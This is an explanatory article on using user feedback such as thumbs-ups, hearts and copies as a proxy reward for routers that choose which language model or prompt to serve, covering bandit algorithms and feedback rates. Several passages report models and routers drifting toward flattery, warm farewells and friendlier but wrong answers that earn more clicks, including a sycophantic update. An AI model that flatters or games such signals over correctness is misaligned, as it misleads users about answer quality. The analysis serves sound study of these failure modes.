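# User feedback as a proxy reward for choosing which language model or prompt to serve

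## The signals and what they stand in for

Companies that offer products built on language models, such as chatbots and coding assistants, have to choose which model answers a request and what prompt it gets. They usually don't know whether earlier answers were right, so they rely instead on what users do, such as how they rate answers, what text they copy, what messages they send next and whether they come back.

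Suppose a user asks how much interest they will pay on a four-year loan of $12,000 at 7% a year, with equal monthly payments. The correct figure is about $1,793. A cheap model multiplies 12,000 by 0.07 by 4 and replies $3,360, ignoring that the borrower pays down the debt each month. An expensive model replies $1,793. The cheap model might also get $1,793 if its instructions tell it to work out the monthly payment first. All three replies read fluently. The operator, meaning the company that runs the service, has a log with the question, the reply, the response time and the cost, but nothing in it marks $3,360 as wrong. A person could quickly check this answer with a spreadsheet, but no company can have a person check every reply, and a draft letter or travel advice has no formula to check against.

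Users often cannot tell whether an answer is correct. Someone who could spot a mistake in a loan calculation, for example, has less need to ask for help with it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which tries to infer readers' preferences from their behaviour, notes that answers from widely used models usually contain no errors obvious to someone unfamiliar with the topic.

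Each of the three ways of answering the loan question is a *serving option*, meaning a model, prompt or setting that the operator could use to answer a request. Vendors sell ranges of models. For example, OpenAI's announcement *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents a flagship model called Sol, a mid-range model called Terra at half the price of its predecessor, and the cheapest model, Luna.

A *router* is software that picks a serving option for each request. The best-known one arrived in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. Fortune (2025) described GPT-5 as a network of models, some weaker and cheaper, others stronger and more expensive. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The router also kept learning from live data on when users switched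 models, which responses they preferred and how responses scored on correctness.

Routers are only one way of making this choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on a $5 plan, who then got the fastest and cheapest model by default. Users on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans now choose the level of "thinking" themselves, and the quick setting automatically switches to a higher level only for safety reasons. According to OpenAI, enterprise customers on one pricing plan could set the router to use a smaller reasoning model. Whoever makes the choice has to judge which option gives good enough answers for the money.

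*Answer quality* here means how correct and useful a competent judge with enough time would rate a response. Such judges are expensive, so operators optimise a *proxy reward*, a measurable signal used in place of answer quality.

### What goes into the log

Users give *explicit feedback* when they deliberately judge a response, for example with a thumbs-down. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour that the operator reads as a judgement, such as copying the text. Some signals are hard to classify. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a report on Meta's AI chatbot, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a heart emoji an implicit signal, although the user has to press and hold the message and then choose the heart.

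GitLab's *Phase 1 DAP User Feedback*, a design note for the software-development platform's coding assistant, adds only two fields to each chat record: thumbs up or down, and the time of the click. GitLab planned to combine these later with response time, tool use and the user's first and last actions into a "sentiment score".

The count of a signal depends on small decisions about how to define it. GitHub counts a suggestion from its coding assistant Copilot as accepted when the developer applies it to a file, inserts it at the cursor or into a terminal, or presses the Copy button. Selecting the same code and pressing Ctrl+C does not count. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI characters that Meta's users chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It treats a conversation as continued if the user writes again within 10 minutes, so a user who takes 15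 minutes to reply is counted as having left.

| Signal | Event in the log | When it arrives | What operators take it to mean | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Click on an icon by the response | Seconds to minutes, often at the end of a chat | The response was helpful or accurate | A pleasant farewell; Nie and colleagues found that users typically click at the end, where flattery is common |
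| Thumbs-down | Click on an icon by the response | Seconds to minutes | The response was wrong or unhelpful | A correct answer that the user did not want to hear |
| Emoji reaction | User picks an emoji, such as a heart, for a message | Seconds to minutes | Strong approval | A warm way of ending the chat, as Han and colleagues observed |
| Copy | Press of a Copy button, or copying by hand where the product records it | Seconds to minutes | The text was good enough to use | User wants to check the text elsewhere or show someone a mistake |
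| Accepted suggestion | Developer applies or inserts proposed code | Seconds to minutes | The code was useful | Developer runs the code to find out whether it works |
| Regenerate | Request for another response to the same message | Seconds to minutes | Dissatisfaction | User wants five slogans to choose from |
| Rephrased question | Next message asks for the same thing in other words | With the next message | The response missed the point | The first wording was unclear |
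| Switch of model | User picks another model from the menu | With the next message or later | The first model was not good enough | A usage limit |
| Continued conversation | Another message within a set time | Within 10 minutes, in Meta's definition | The response was engaging | The answer was incomplete, so the user has to ask again |
| Next-day return | User opens the product the following day | A day | The product is useful | Habit, or a task left unfinished |

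Companies interpret some of these signals differently. Nie and colleagues treat a further message as a sign that the content was engaging and satisfactory. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, though the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Both positions are reasonable for their products. A fictional character is meant for long chats, but the borrower who writes back within 10 minutes may be doubting the $3,360 figure.

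Model switches also need filtering, since some happen only because a user reached a usage limit. On ChatGPT's $200 plan, a user who exhausts the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to an older model, and other subscribers who hit a limit can pick another model or wait, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. An operator that feeds these switches into its router counts them as complaints about the model.

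### From a click to a good answer

A simple formula makes the gap between signal and quality easier to see. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write a copy event as

$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

where *Y* is 1 if the user copies the response, *Y\** is 1 if the user likes it, and *T* is 1 if the user is in a situation where they act on their liking. A copy happens only when both are 1. Someone who reads a good answer, remembers it and closes the window produces *Y* = 0, exactly as a dissatisfied user does. The formula also assumes that nobody copies a response they dislike, which is a simplification, since people do paste bad answers into messages to colleagues.

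*Y\**, *T* and *Y* do not measure correctness. *Y\** stands for preference, so a borrower who likes the clear reply of $3,360 and pastes it into a budget produces *Y\** = 1, *T* = 1 and *Y* = 1 whether or not the figure is right. Better statistics about who copies and when could recover *Y\** more accurately, but *Y\** would still measure only what the user liked.

Han and colleagues require a feedback signal to be plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They admit that the choice of signal often begins with "vibes". To test the last requirement, they compared users' first-day reactions with whether the same users were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts on day one. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same rise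 in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

So the reactions carry information about how people feel about the product. But the comparison is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both give hearts and keep using it. It also checks one kind of user behaviour against another without anyone judging the quality of the answers, so a chatbot that gave charming but wrong answers could do well on both.

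### Why operators use them anyway

Cost is the most obvious reason. An expert who grades responses needs training, instructions and pay, while the service logs copies and follow-up messages during normal use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that asking users directly can also interrupt what they were doing.

The signals also come from the people the product is for. Han and colleagues argue that hired annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share everyday users' priorities. This argument is strong for matters of taste, since nobody can judge better than the user whether a birthday poem sounds right. It is much weaker for the loan calculation, because an annotator with a spreadsheet knows something the borrower does not.

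Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models, may have little to do with live traffic. The seventh version of Meta's character model scored 50.5% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from. An operator choosing by that score would have kept the Llama model, even though few people talk to an AI character to do competition mathematics.

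Traffic also changes, so a fixed measure of response quality can become outdated within weeks, while users provide new signals every day. Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two responses annotators would prefer, using data up to late September 2024. It agreed with the annotators on 72.5% of pairs from its newest batch of data, but on only 57.2% of pairs from the next batch, in October, where guessing would give 50%.

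However, the same team found its user data noisy even after extensive filtering, and kept annotators' preferences as the main reward.

### Choosing an option and training on the signal

An operator can use a signal to choose among existing models, either for each request through a router or once for all users when it picks a version to release. It can also train a model on the signal, so that the model learns to give responses that earn more of it. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both ways. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists them among the training rewards for a GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew within days in April 2025, and among the metrics it checks when it tests a new model on a small number of users.

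Such a trial is an *A/B test*, an experiment that assigns users at random to two or more serving options and compares the results. Without random assignment, an operator that gave the expensive model to paying customers could not separate the model's effect from the habits of people who pay. Nie and colleagues typically send 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, wait a week, and report the *lift*, the percentage by which the new model's average exceeds the old one's. Rare signals require a lot of traffic. In one test by Han and colleagues, each version answered at least a million prompts and users gave hearts to about 0.1% of responses, roughly 1,000 per million for the baseline and 1,097 per million for a version mildly trained to earn them. They calculate that a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the two versions were equally likely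 to receive hearts. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the test assigned whole users and one user can leave many hearts. Random assignment can establish that the new model caused the extra hearts, but not that its answers were better.

Training on a signal usually starts with a *reward model*, which learns to predict a judgement or a user signal from a conversation and a response. Han and colleagues built one for hearts from a million examples, then used it both to compare chatbot versions and to supply part of the reward in training. When it scored ten successive versions on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, the average scores closely tracked the actual changes in the rate of hearts (a correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). This result covers only hearts, and the team warns that the reward model, used alone, would put too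 much weight on positive tone.

Training a model on user feedback optimizes for that feedback more strongly than using it to choose between existing options. The worst a router can do on any request is pick the weakest of its options, while training can move a model towards responses that none of those options would have written. Some methods fall between the two. Nie and colleagues have models write several candidate responses, rank them partly by predicted thumbs-ups, and train on the top-ranked ones. They decided against using the predictions directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, because a model could too easily learn to exploit the predictions' biases.

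Choosing between models is optimisation, just as training is, and its effects accumulate over repeated choices. Meta deployed eight versions of its characters after the public launch and tested each for engagement. If the chattier candidate won every such round, the product would grow chattier even if no one trained a model to chat. Training experiments are therefore evidence about the signal as well as about training. When a model trained with hearts as its reward starts saying goodbye more often, this indicates that hearts reward goodbyes, and a router that selects for hearts will favour whichever of its options already says goodbye the most. The size of the effect may differ, since choosing among existing options can change behaviour far less than training can.

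Training results can also indicate how useful a signal is. Liu and colleagues studied follow-up messages in two large collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They tested whether a model improved when its training used the content of the feedback, such as a request for clarification, as well as whether the feedback was positive or negative. Using the content helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on the longer and more complex tasks of WildBench. The training method may be partly responsible. Still, the WildBench result is important because the choice between a cheap and an expensive model is likely to matter most for complex requests.

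## How a router learns from feedback which model or prompt to serve

When a router sends the loan question to the cheap model, the log records what the user did with that model's reply. The expensive model didn't generate a reply, so there is no record of what the same user would have done with one, and the router can learn about an option only by serving it to someone.

Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines learns what each one pays only by playing it. In a *contextual bandit*, the gambler also gets some information before each round, which for a router is the request. *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints* (Panda, Magazine and colleagues, 2025) compares routing with choosing a news article for each website visitor, where the site records clicks only on the articles it showed.

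### The loop

Every request goes through the same steps:

1. The router turns the request into features, meaning a list of numbers. Usually an embedding model does this, which gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.
2. The router picks a serving option, using the features and its estimates from earlier feedback.
3. The chosen option writes the response, and the log records what it cost.
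4. A signal arrives, such as a thumbs-up or, for GPT-5's router, a switch to another model. Often nothing arrives, and a signal such as a next-day return comes only after the router has handled many more requests.
5. The router updates its estimate for the option it served.

The operator wants good signals and low costs, so it combines the two into one reward:

$$r = s - \lambda c$$

Here *s* is the signal (1 for a thumbs-up, 0 for none), *c* is the cost of the response in cents, and *λ* is the price weight, the amount of signal the operator would give up to save one cent.

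Always serving the option with the best record so far is risky. A model that earns thumbs-ups on 1.5% of its responses has a 22% chance of earning none in its first 100. If another model earned one in that time, the router would permanently stop serving the first model, even if it was better. Bandit algorithms avoid this through *exploration*, which means sometimes serving an option that does not currently look best to collect more feedback on it.

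Exploration has a price, which researchers measure as *regret*. Over *T* requests,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_t^{*} - r_t \right)$$

where $r_t^{*}$ is the expected reward of the best option for request *t* and $r_t$ is the expected reward of the option that the router served. A router that picks at random forever adds the same average regret with every request. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the traffic, often in proportion to the square root of *T*, so that 100 times as many requests bring only 10 times as much regret.

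### Thompson sampling with two models

*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, explores by making random guesses about each model's thumbs-up rate, which become more precise as feedback accumulates. Suppose an expensive model gets a thumbs-up on 1.5% of its responses and costs 1 cent per response, while a cheap one gets 1.2% and costs 0.2 cents. The router isn't given the thumbs-up rates, so it estimates each one with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible rate is and is set by two numbers. Both models start at Beta(1, 1), which makes every rate equally likely. Each thumbs-up adds 1 to a model's first number, and each response without one adds 1 to its second.

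After 2,000 responses from each model, with 30 thumbs-ups for the expensive one and 24 for the cheap one, the curves are Beta(31, 1971) and Beta(25, 1977). For the next request the router draws one random rate from each curve, say 1.38% for the expensive model and 1.31% for the cheap one. With a price weight of 0.002 for each cent, the two scores are

$$0.0138 - 0.002 \times 1 = 0.0118 \qquad 0.0131 - 0.002 \times 0.2 = 0.0127$$

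and the router serves the cheap model. If the user clicks thumbs-up, the cheap model's curve becomes Beta(26, 1977) and its average rises from 1.249% to 1.298%. If the user does nothing, the curve becomes Beta(25, 1978) and the average slips to 1.248%. The expensive model's curve stays as it was.

At these counts the expensive model would win about 65% of such draws. As the counts grow, the curves narrow, the draws stay closer to the true rates and the expensive model wins more often. The price weight determines which model should win in the end:

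| Price weight for each cent | Expensive model's expected reward | Cheap model's expected reward | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01500 | 0.01200 | Expensive |
| 0.002 | 0.01300 | 0.01160 | Expensive |
| 0.00375 | 0.01125 | 0.01125 | Tie |
| 0.005 | 0.01000 | 0.01100 | Cheap |

The choice flips at a price weight of 0.00375 because the expensive model earns 0.003 more thumbs-ups per response and costs 0.8 cents more, and 0.003 / 0.8 = 0.00375. Moving 1,000 requests to the expensive model costs $8 more and brings three more thumbs-ups, or about $2.67 per extra thumbs-up. Nobody knows what a thumbs-up is worth, so picking a price weight is a business judgement, and here it matters as much as the feedback.

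Rare signals also slow learning. Each model must answer about 12,000 requests before the gap between 1.5% and 1.2% is twice its standard error, the usual measure of random variation. With a price weight of 0.002, the gap in expected reward shrinks to 0.0014, and reaching the same ratio takes about 54,000 requests per model. Choosing the wrong model does little harm when the two are that close, at least as measured by thumbs-ups.

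This simple version counts silence as a failure, although many satisfied users never click anything. It also ignores what the request is about. An operator could keep separate curves for coding, translation and a few other categories, but that stops working once hundreds of numbers describe each request.

### LinUCB and PILOT

LinUCB, a 2010 algorithm for recommending news articles, handles such requests by assuming that an option's expected reward is a weighted sum of the request's features. It learns one set of weights, $\theta_a$, for each option *a*. For a request with features *x*, it serves the option with the highest value of

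$$x^\top \theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

The first term is the predicted reward, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix $A_a$ accumulates the features of the requests that option *a* has already answered, so the bonus is large when few of those requests resembled the new one. The parameter *α* scales the bonus. After each response, the router adds $x x^\top$ to $A_a$, adds $r x$ to a running total $b_a$, and recalculates the weights as $\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound, because the router acts on an optimistic estimate of each option's reward.

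If every request had one feature with the value 1, and $A_a$ started at 1, the bonus would be *α* divided by the square root of one plus the number of responses so far. With *α* = 1, it would fall to 0.1 after 99 responses, to 0.01 after 9,999, and to 0.003, the gap between the two models above, after about 111,000. Panda and colleagues tried values of *α* from 1 to 10 on scores from 0 to 1, and an operator that used those values for thumbs-ups would keep exploring for a very long time.

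*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) compares LinUCB with a linear form of Thompson sampling on three routing benchmarks, each at three levels of concern for cost. Thompson sampling scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons, though never by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ordinary LinUCB starts with all weights at zero, so its first choices are little better than guesses. Panda and colleagues designed PILOT to start from votes that people had already cast on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers to the same question. PILOT first learns to place questions close together if the same model won on them. It then places each model close to the questions on which people preferred it, which gives a starting vector $\theta_a^{\text{pref}}$. The bandit begins with

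$$A_a = \kappa_a I, \qquad b_a = \kappa_a \theta_a^{\text{pref}}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, so the first estimate of the weights is exactly $\theta_a^{\text{pref}}$. A larger $\kappa_a$ means that it takes more live feedback to move the router away from the old votes. For a close relative of LinUCB, the team proved that this start lowers the upper limit on regret if the starting vector is at least as near to the true weights as zero is. A tax-advice service may not meet that condition with votes from general chat.

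PILOT controls spending separately, after the learning phase. The operator sets a total budget, and a model may answer a request only if its expected reward per unit of cost exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises as the budget runs down, so in effect the price weight starts low and ends high.

The team tested PILOT on RouterBench, a collection of 36,497 stored questions with the answers and costs of 11 models. With all task types included, it reached 93% of GPT-4's score at 25% of the cost. It sent 94% of the mathematics questions to Claude v1, which was good at them and cheaper. Panda and colleagues motivate the method with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the feedback in this test was RouterBench's own score, which comes from a match with the reference answer or a grade by GPT-4, so the only human judgements were the Arena votes.

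### Changing the price weight without retraining

Operators change their minds about cost, and different customers want different things. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, present BaRP, a router that takes the trade-off as an input alongside the request. Its reward is

$$r = w_q q - w_c \min(c/\tau, 1)$$

where *q* is a quality score between 0 and 1, the weights $w_q$ and $w_c$ add up to 1, and *τ* is a cap that puts cost on the same scale as quality. During training the program picks the weights at random for each request, chooses a model, and makes that choice more likely in future if the reward beat the average of its batch. An extra term in the training objective stops the router from settling on one model too early. Afterwards an operator can raise the weight on cost from 0.2 to 0.8 and cut average spending by about 80%, without training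 again.

Averaged over eight tasks, BaRP scored 70.8% at $0.00047 per request, while always using the largest model scored 68.5% at $0.00329. Wei and colleagues simulated the training feedback from stored benchmark logs by hiding the scores of the models BaRP did not choose. Its "user preferences" were the random weights. Once trained, the router always serves its top choice and no longer explores, so an operator would need some other way to notice that a cheaper model had improved.

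Sridhar and colleagues included BaRP in their comparison as well. Linear Thompson sampling, a much simpler method, beat it in seven of nine cases.

### Asking users to compare two responses

A thumbs-up rate of 1.5% gives the router very little to learn from. The router could instead show users two responses and ask which is better, a setup researchers call a *dueling bandit*. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that people find comparing responses easier than scoring them, particularly for open-ended questions.

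To learn from such choices, their router assumes that each option has a hidden utility for a request, which combines the user's satisfaction with the model's performance and cost. The probability that the user prefers option 1 to option 2 is then

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_1 - u_2)}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a user has a 50% chance of preferring either of two models with equal utilities, and a 73% chance of preferring a model whose utility is higher by 1. The router draws two random sets of weights that fit the past comparisons, as in Thompson sampling, and serves the model with the highest estimated utility under each set. Regret in a round is the best model's utility minus the average utility of the two models served. It is zero only when the router picks the best model both times, and such a round gives no comparison between different models.

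The router has to request two responses whenever the nominations differ. In the example above, the two responses cost 1.2 cents together, though the cheap model could have answered the request for 0.2 cents.

Chiang and colleagues found that how well the router learned depended heavily on the features. When they described each model with a general-purpose embedding from OpenAI in either of two simple ways, regret kept rising at almost the same rate, so the router hardly learned. It learned well once they had tuned an embedding model to separate types of question and described each model by the types it was good at. For these tests, a program generated the preferences from RouterBench's performance figures. A second set of tests used ChatGPT's comparisons of answers in the MixInstruct dataset, so neither set used preferences from users.

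With real users, a comparison might alert them to an error, which a thumbs-up on a single reply can't do. A borrower who sees $3,360 next to $1,793 learns that one of the figures is wrong, but still has to work out which, and may pick the reply with the clearer explanation.

### SLARouter and guaranteed satisfaction rates

Business customers often want quality guaranteed in a contract called a service level agreement, which might require satisfactory responses to 70% of requests. *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees* (Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) presents SLARouter, a router designed to meet such a target at the lowest cost.

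SLARouter explores on request number *t* with probability

$$p_t = \min\left(1, \frac{k}{\sqrt[4]{t}}\right)$$

The experiments used *k* = 0.1, which gives an exploration rate of 5% at the 16th request and 1% at the 10,000th. When the router explores, it picks a model uniformly at random. If the user then gives feedback, the router adds the request, the model and the verdict to the training data of a *satisfaction predictor*, a small neural network that estimates, for a given request, the probability that each model's response would satisfy the user. Each verdict corrects only the estimate for the model that produced the response.

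The router does not train on feedback from the other requests, because that could bias it. A router that sent only easy questions to the cheap model and then learned from the results would overrate that model on hard ones. Random choice removes this bias, but not the bias that arises when annoyed users click more often than contented ones, because the proofs assume that every response has the same chance of receiving feedback.

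The schedule produces few examples. With *k* = 0.1, it makes about 133 random choices in the first 10,000 requests. Woisetschläger and colleagues note that fewer than 5% of requests may get any feedback in practice. At 5%, the predictor would have about seven examples across all the models, and about 210 after a million requests. A small operator would need a larger *k*, which would give more of its users a randomly chosen model.

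When it is not exploring, SLARouter serves the model *m* with the lowest value of

$$V C_m + Q\,(g - \hat{s}_m)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's cost, $\hat{s}_m$ is its predicted chance of satisfying the user, *g* is the target rate and *V* sets the importance of cost. *Q* is a running total of how far the service has fallen behind. After each response with a verdict *s*, which is 1 for satisfied and 0 for not,

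$$Q \leftarrow \max(0,\; Q + g - s)$$

With a target of 70%, each failure adds 0.7 to *Q* and each success subtracts 0.3. Suppose that *V* is 1, that the expensive model costs 1 cent and has a predicted 90% chance of satisfying the user, and that the cheap model costs 0.2 cents and has a predicted 70% chance. The router then chooses the expensive model only when *Q* is above 4. Starting from zero, *Q* reaches 4.2 after six failures in a row, and the router switches to the expensive model. One success lowers *Q* to 3.9, and the router switches back to the cheap one.

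Most users give no feedback, and in those cases the router puts the predictor's estimate into the formula in place of *s*. An estimate of 0.9, for example, lowers *Q* by 0.2. If the predictor is too optimistic, the service looks better than it is. Under the mathematical guarantee, the long-run shortfall from the target can therefore be as large as the share of requests without feedback multiplied by an error term that depends on how good the predictor can get. The team suggests setting the target slightly above the level in the contract.

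Woisetschläger and colleagues tested SLARouter on 11 benchmarks with four Qwen 3.5 models, which have between 2 billion and 122 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). They measured cost as energy, in megajoules. These are the averages, with an overall target of 70%:

| Method | Energy (MJ) | Requests satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Always the 2B model | 0.22 | 56.5% |
| Always the 9B model | 0.33 | 69.4% |
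| Always the 35B model | 0.55 | 73.2% |
| Always the 122B model | 1.52 | 74.9% |
| SLARouter | 0.59 | 70.7% |
| MESS+, an earlier router that expects complete feedback | 0.59 | 68.7% |
| CARROT, a router trained in advance | 0.74 | 71.6% |
| Causal LLM Routing, also trained in advance | 1.31 | 71.8% |

SLARouter was 1.25 times cheaper than CARROT and 2.2 times cheaper than Causal LLM Routing. Part of that advantage arises because the other two methods' costs include their initial training. This one-off cost would matter less with more traffic.

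Always using the 35B model, without a router, took less energy than SLARouter and satisfied more requests. On nine of the 11 benchmarks, at least one model used alone met the target with less energy than SLARouter. The exceptions were a planning benchmark and a set of graduate-level science questions, where the models differed more and the target was harder to reach. SLARouter sent 26% of all requests to the 122B model, which used almost three times as much energy as the 35B model for a gain of 1.7 percentage points. The router still has some value because an operator wouldn't know in advance which single model to choose, though the operator could also have found out with a short trial of all four.

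In these results, "satisfied" means the answer matched the benchmark's answer key. The program revealed that label for 20% of requests and treated it as user feedback. When the team filled in the missing labels with GPT-5.4's verdicts, these agreed with the key 94.4% of the time on the planning benchmark and 87.9% on the science questions.

SLARouter's guarantee concerns expected satisfaction, so bad luck could still push an actual month below the target. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) aims for a stricter guarantee, that the share of satisfied requests over the whole period reaches the target with, say, 95% probability. Its router also keeps a running total of the shortfall, combines it with optimistic estimates like LinUCB's, and aims slightly above the target to allow for bad luck. It needs a verdict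 on every response and a fallback model whose satisfaction rate the operator already knows to be high enough, and a service that relies on occasional thumbs-ups has neither.

### Paying for grades and filling gaps with predictions

If users supply too little feedback, the operator can buy some from human graders or from a stronger model acting as a judge. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, ask how best to spend a budget of *m* grades on *T* requests. With *K* options and *d* features, they prove that regret grows no faster than

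$$d\,T\sqrt{K/m}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Grading one response in 100 instead of all of them therefore raises this limit tenfold.

Their algorithm can grade an earlier response instead of the latest one. It looks through the requests that a model has answered and picks the one whose features differ most from those already graded. In a simulation with 60,000 requests, six models and 20,000 grades, this led to a regret of 1,568, compared with 2,091 when grading the current response. With 1,000 grades it helped less, reducing regret from 3,790 to 3,583.

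In the same simulation, when the algorithm received grades for all six models on each selected request, 1,000 requests were enough to bring regret down to 673. That takes 6,000 grades, plus the cost of generating the responses that no user saw, but regret was far lower than with 20,000 grades of served responses. An operator that pays for grading may do better to compare all its models on a small number of requests. The grades came from GPT-4, in a dataset called Nectar, and other tests by Wei and colleagues used RouterBench scores.

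It is cheaper to predict the missing rewards. Sridhar and colleagues train a model on past results to estimate how well the options the router did not choose would have done. They call these estimates *surrogate rewards*. If the estimates are accurate and cover *m* additional models per request, the router learns as though it had *K*/(*m* + 1) options instead of *K*. Errors in the estimates add to its regret.

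The team compared two ways of using predicted rewards. The first trains one learner on real and predicted rewards together. The second trains one learner on real rewards only and another on both kinds, and gives more influence to whichever has been doing better. On RouterBench, with little weight on cost, the linear version of the first method scored 0.635, worse than the 0.651 of linear Thompson sampling, which uses no predictions. The linear version of the second scored 0.675. All the rewards in these tests, real and predicted, came from benchmark scores and costs.

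### Choosing prompts

The same algorithms can choose prompts, because they need only a list of options and a reward for the one they served. In the loan example, Thompson sampling keeps one Beta curve for each of the three serving options and works as before. Prompting the cheap model to work out the monthly payment first makes its response longer, and the cost has to include that extra length.

The number of options grows quickly. Two models with five prompts each make ten options, and in the formula for the grading budget, going from two options to ten raises the limit on regret by a factor of about 2.2. One way to handle this is to describe each option by its features, as Chiang and colleagues and Anjarlekar and colleagues do for models. A prompt's features could include its length and whether it asks for intermediate steps. The router then learns one shared set of weights, so feedback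 on "work it out step by step" with one model also changes the estimate for the same instruction with another. This gives the router a reasonable first estimate for a new prompt before any feedback on it arrives. The estimate will be poor if the instruction helps only the weaker model, unless the features include the combination of model and instruction.

Prompts also make it easier to raise the feedback signal without improving the answers. Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a chat, so a bandit rewarded for them may well settle on a prompt that tells the model to finish with a warm compliment, which adds almost nothing to the serving cost.

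### Low regret on the wrong signal

The tests of PILOT, BaRP, SLARouter, the dueling router, the grading budget and surrogate rewards all replayed stored answers with known scores rather than putting a router in front of users. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, since only stored answers show what the models a router didn't choose would have done. But most of the scores depended on whether the answer was correct, which made them a much better signal than a chatbot's users provide. The results therefore show how fast these methods find a good model when the reward is close to answer quality, but not how well they choose when the reward is a click.

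The regret proofs don't close this gap, because regret is measured in whatever reward the operator supplies. Suppose the cheap model gets 60% of loan questions right and the expensive one 95%, but the cheap model's friendlier tone gets it slightly more thumbs-ups. A router with zero regret would send every loan question to the cheap model, and a router still learning would do so more consistently as it collected more data. In SLARouter, each borrower's thumbs-up on the answer $3,360 would subtract 0.3 from the running total of failures, giving the router less reason to try the model that answers $1,793.

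## Who leaves feedback and what silence means

A router can learn what a user thought of an answer only if the user reacts to it, and most never do. Woisetschläger and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of requests get any feedback, and they cite two works for this. One, *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022), is about recommender systems, not chatbots. The real source is the other, *From Metrics to Meaning*, by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues at Amazon, which the citation lists under the wrong author's name. It describes a single Amazon chatbot over two months. Users rated the answers to 58 of 1,413 questions in February (4.1%) and 212 of 6,616 in March (3.2%).

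Other products get far less feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used Cider Chat, Google's internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns. The hearts that Han and colleagues studied are even rarer.

Feedback rates are much higher when researchers also count what users write. *WildFeedback* (2024), for example, searched the WildChat conversations for messages such as "thank you" or "revise it". Feedback rates are higher still when someone asks users for a rating, as in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), where trial participants agreed to rate each finished analysis.

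| Product or dataset | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot | Hearts per message | 0.1% |
| Cider Chat | Thumbs per turn | 0.6% |
| Cider Chat | Conversations with at least one thumb | 2% |
| Amazon's chatbot | Thumbs per question | 3.2% to 4.1% |
| WildChat | Conversations of several turns with written praise or complaint | 12.8% |
| Genomic analysis agent | Requested ratings per conversation | 86.5% |

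Some users don't know that they can give feedback. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 users, and about a third of the reasons they gave for never clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down were that they had not noticed the option. Others see no point in interrupting their work. In Cider Chat, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and only 1% a positive one. Nam and colleagues suggest that one reason is that complaining may produce a better answer. On Amazon's chatbot, 85% of the votes in March were thumbs-down.

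### What rarity costs

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a new model earns 10% more thumbs-ups than the old one. The usual standard is a test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of responses that each option needs is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

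where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two thumbs-up rates. When the rates are small, cutting both to a tenth multiplies *n* by about ten.

| Old model's rate | New model's rate | Responses needed per option |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 31,000 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.55% | 328,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.6 million |

Amazon's chatbot received 31 thumbs-ups in March, a rate of just under 0.5%. At that month's traffic, the test would take more than eight years. Meta can collect 1.6 million responses quickly, but most operators have traffic much closer to that of Amazon's chatbot. They can detect only large differences, or use a more frequent signal that may be less informative about the answer.

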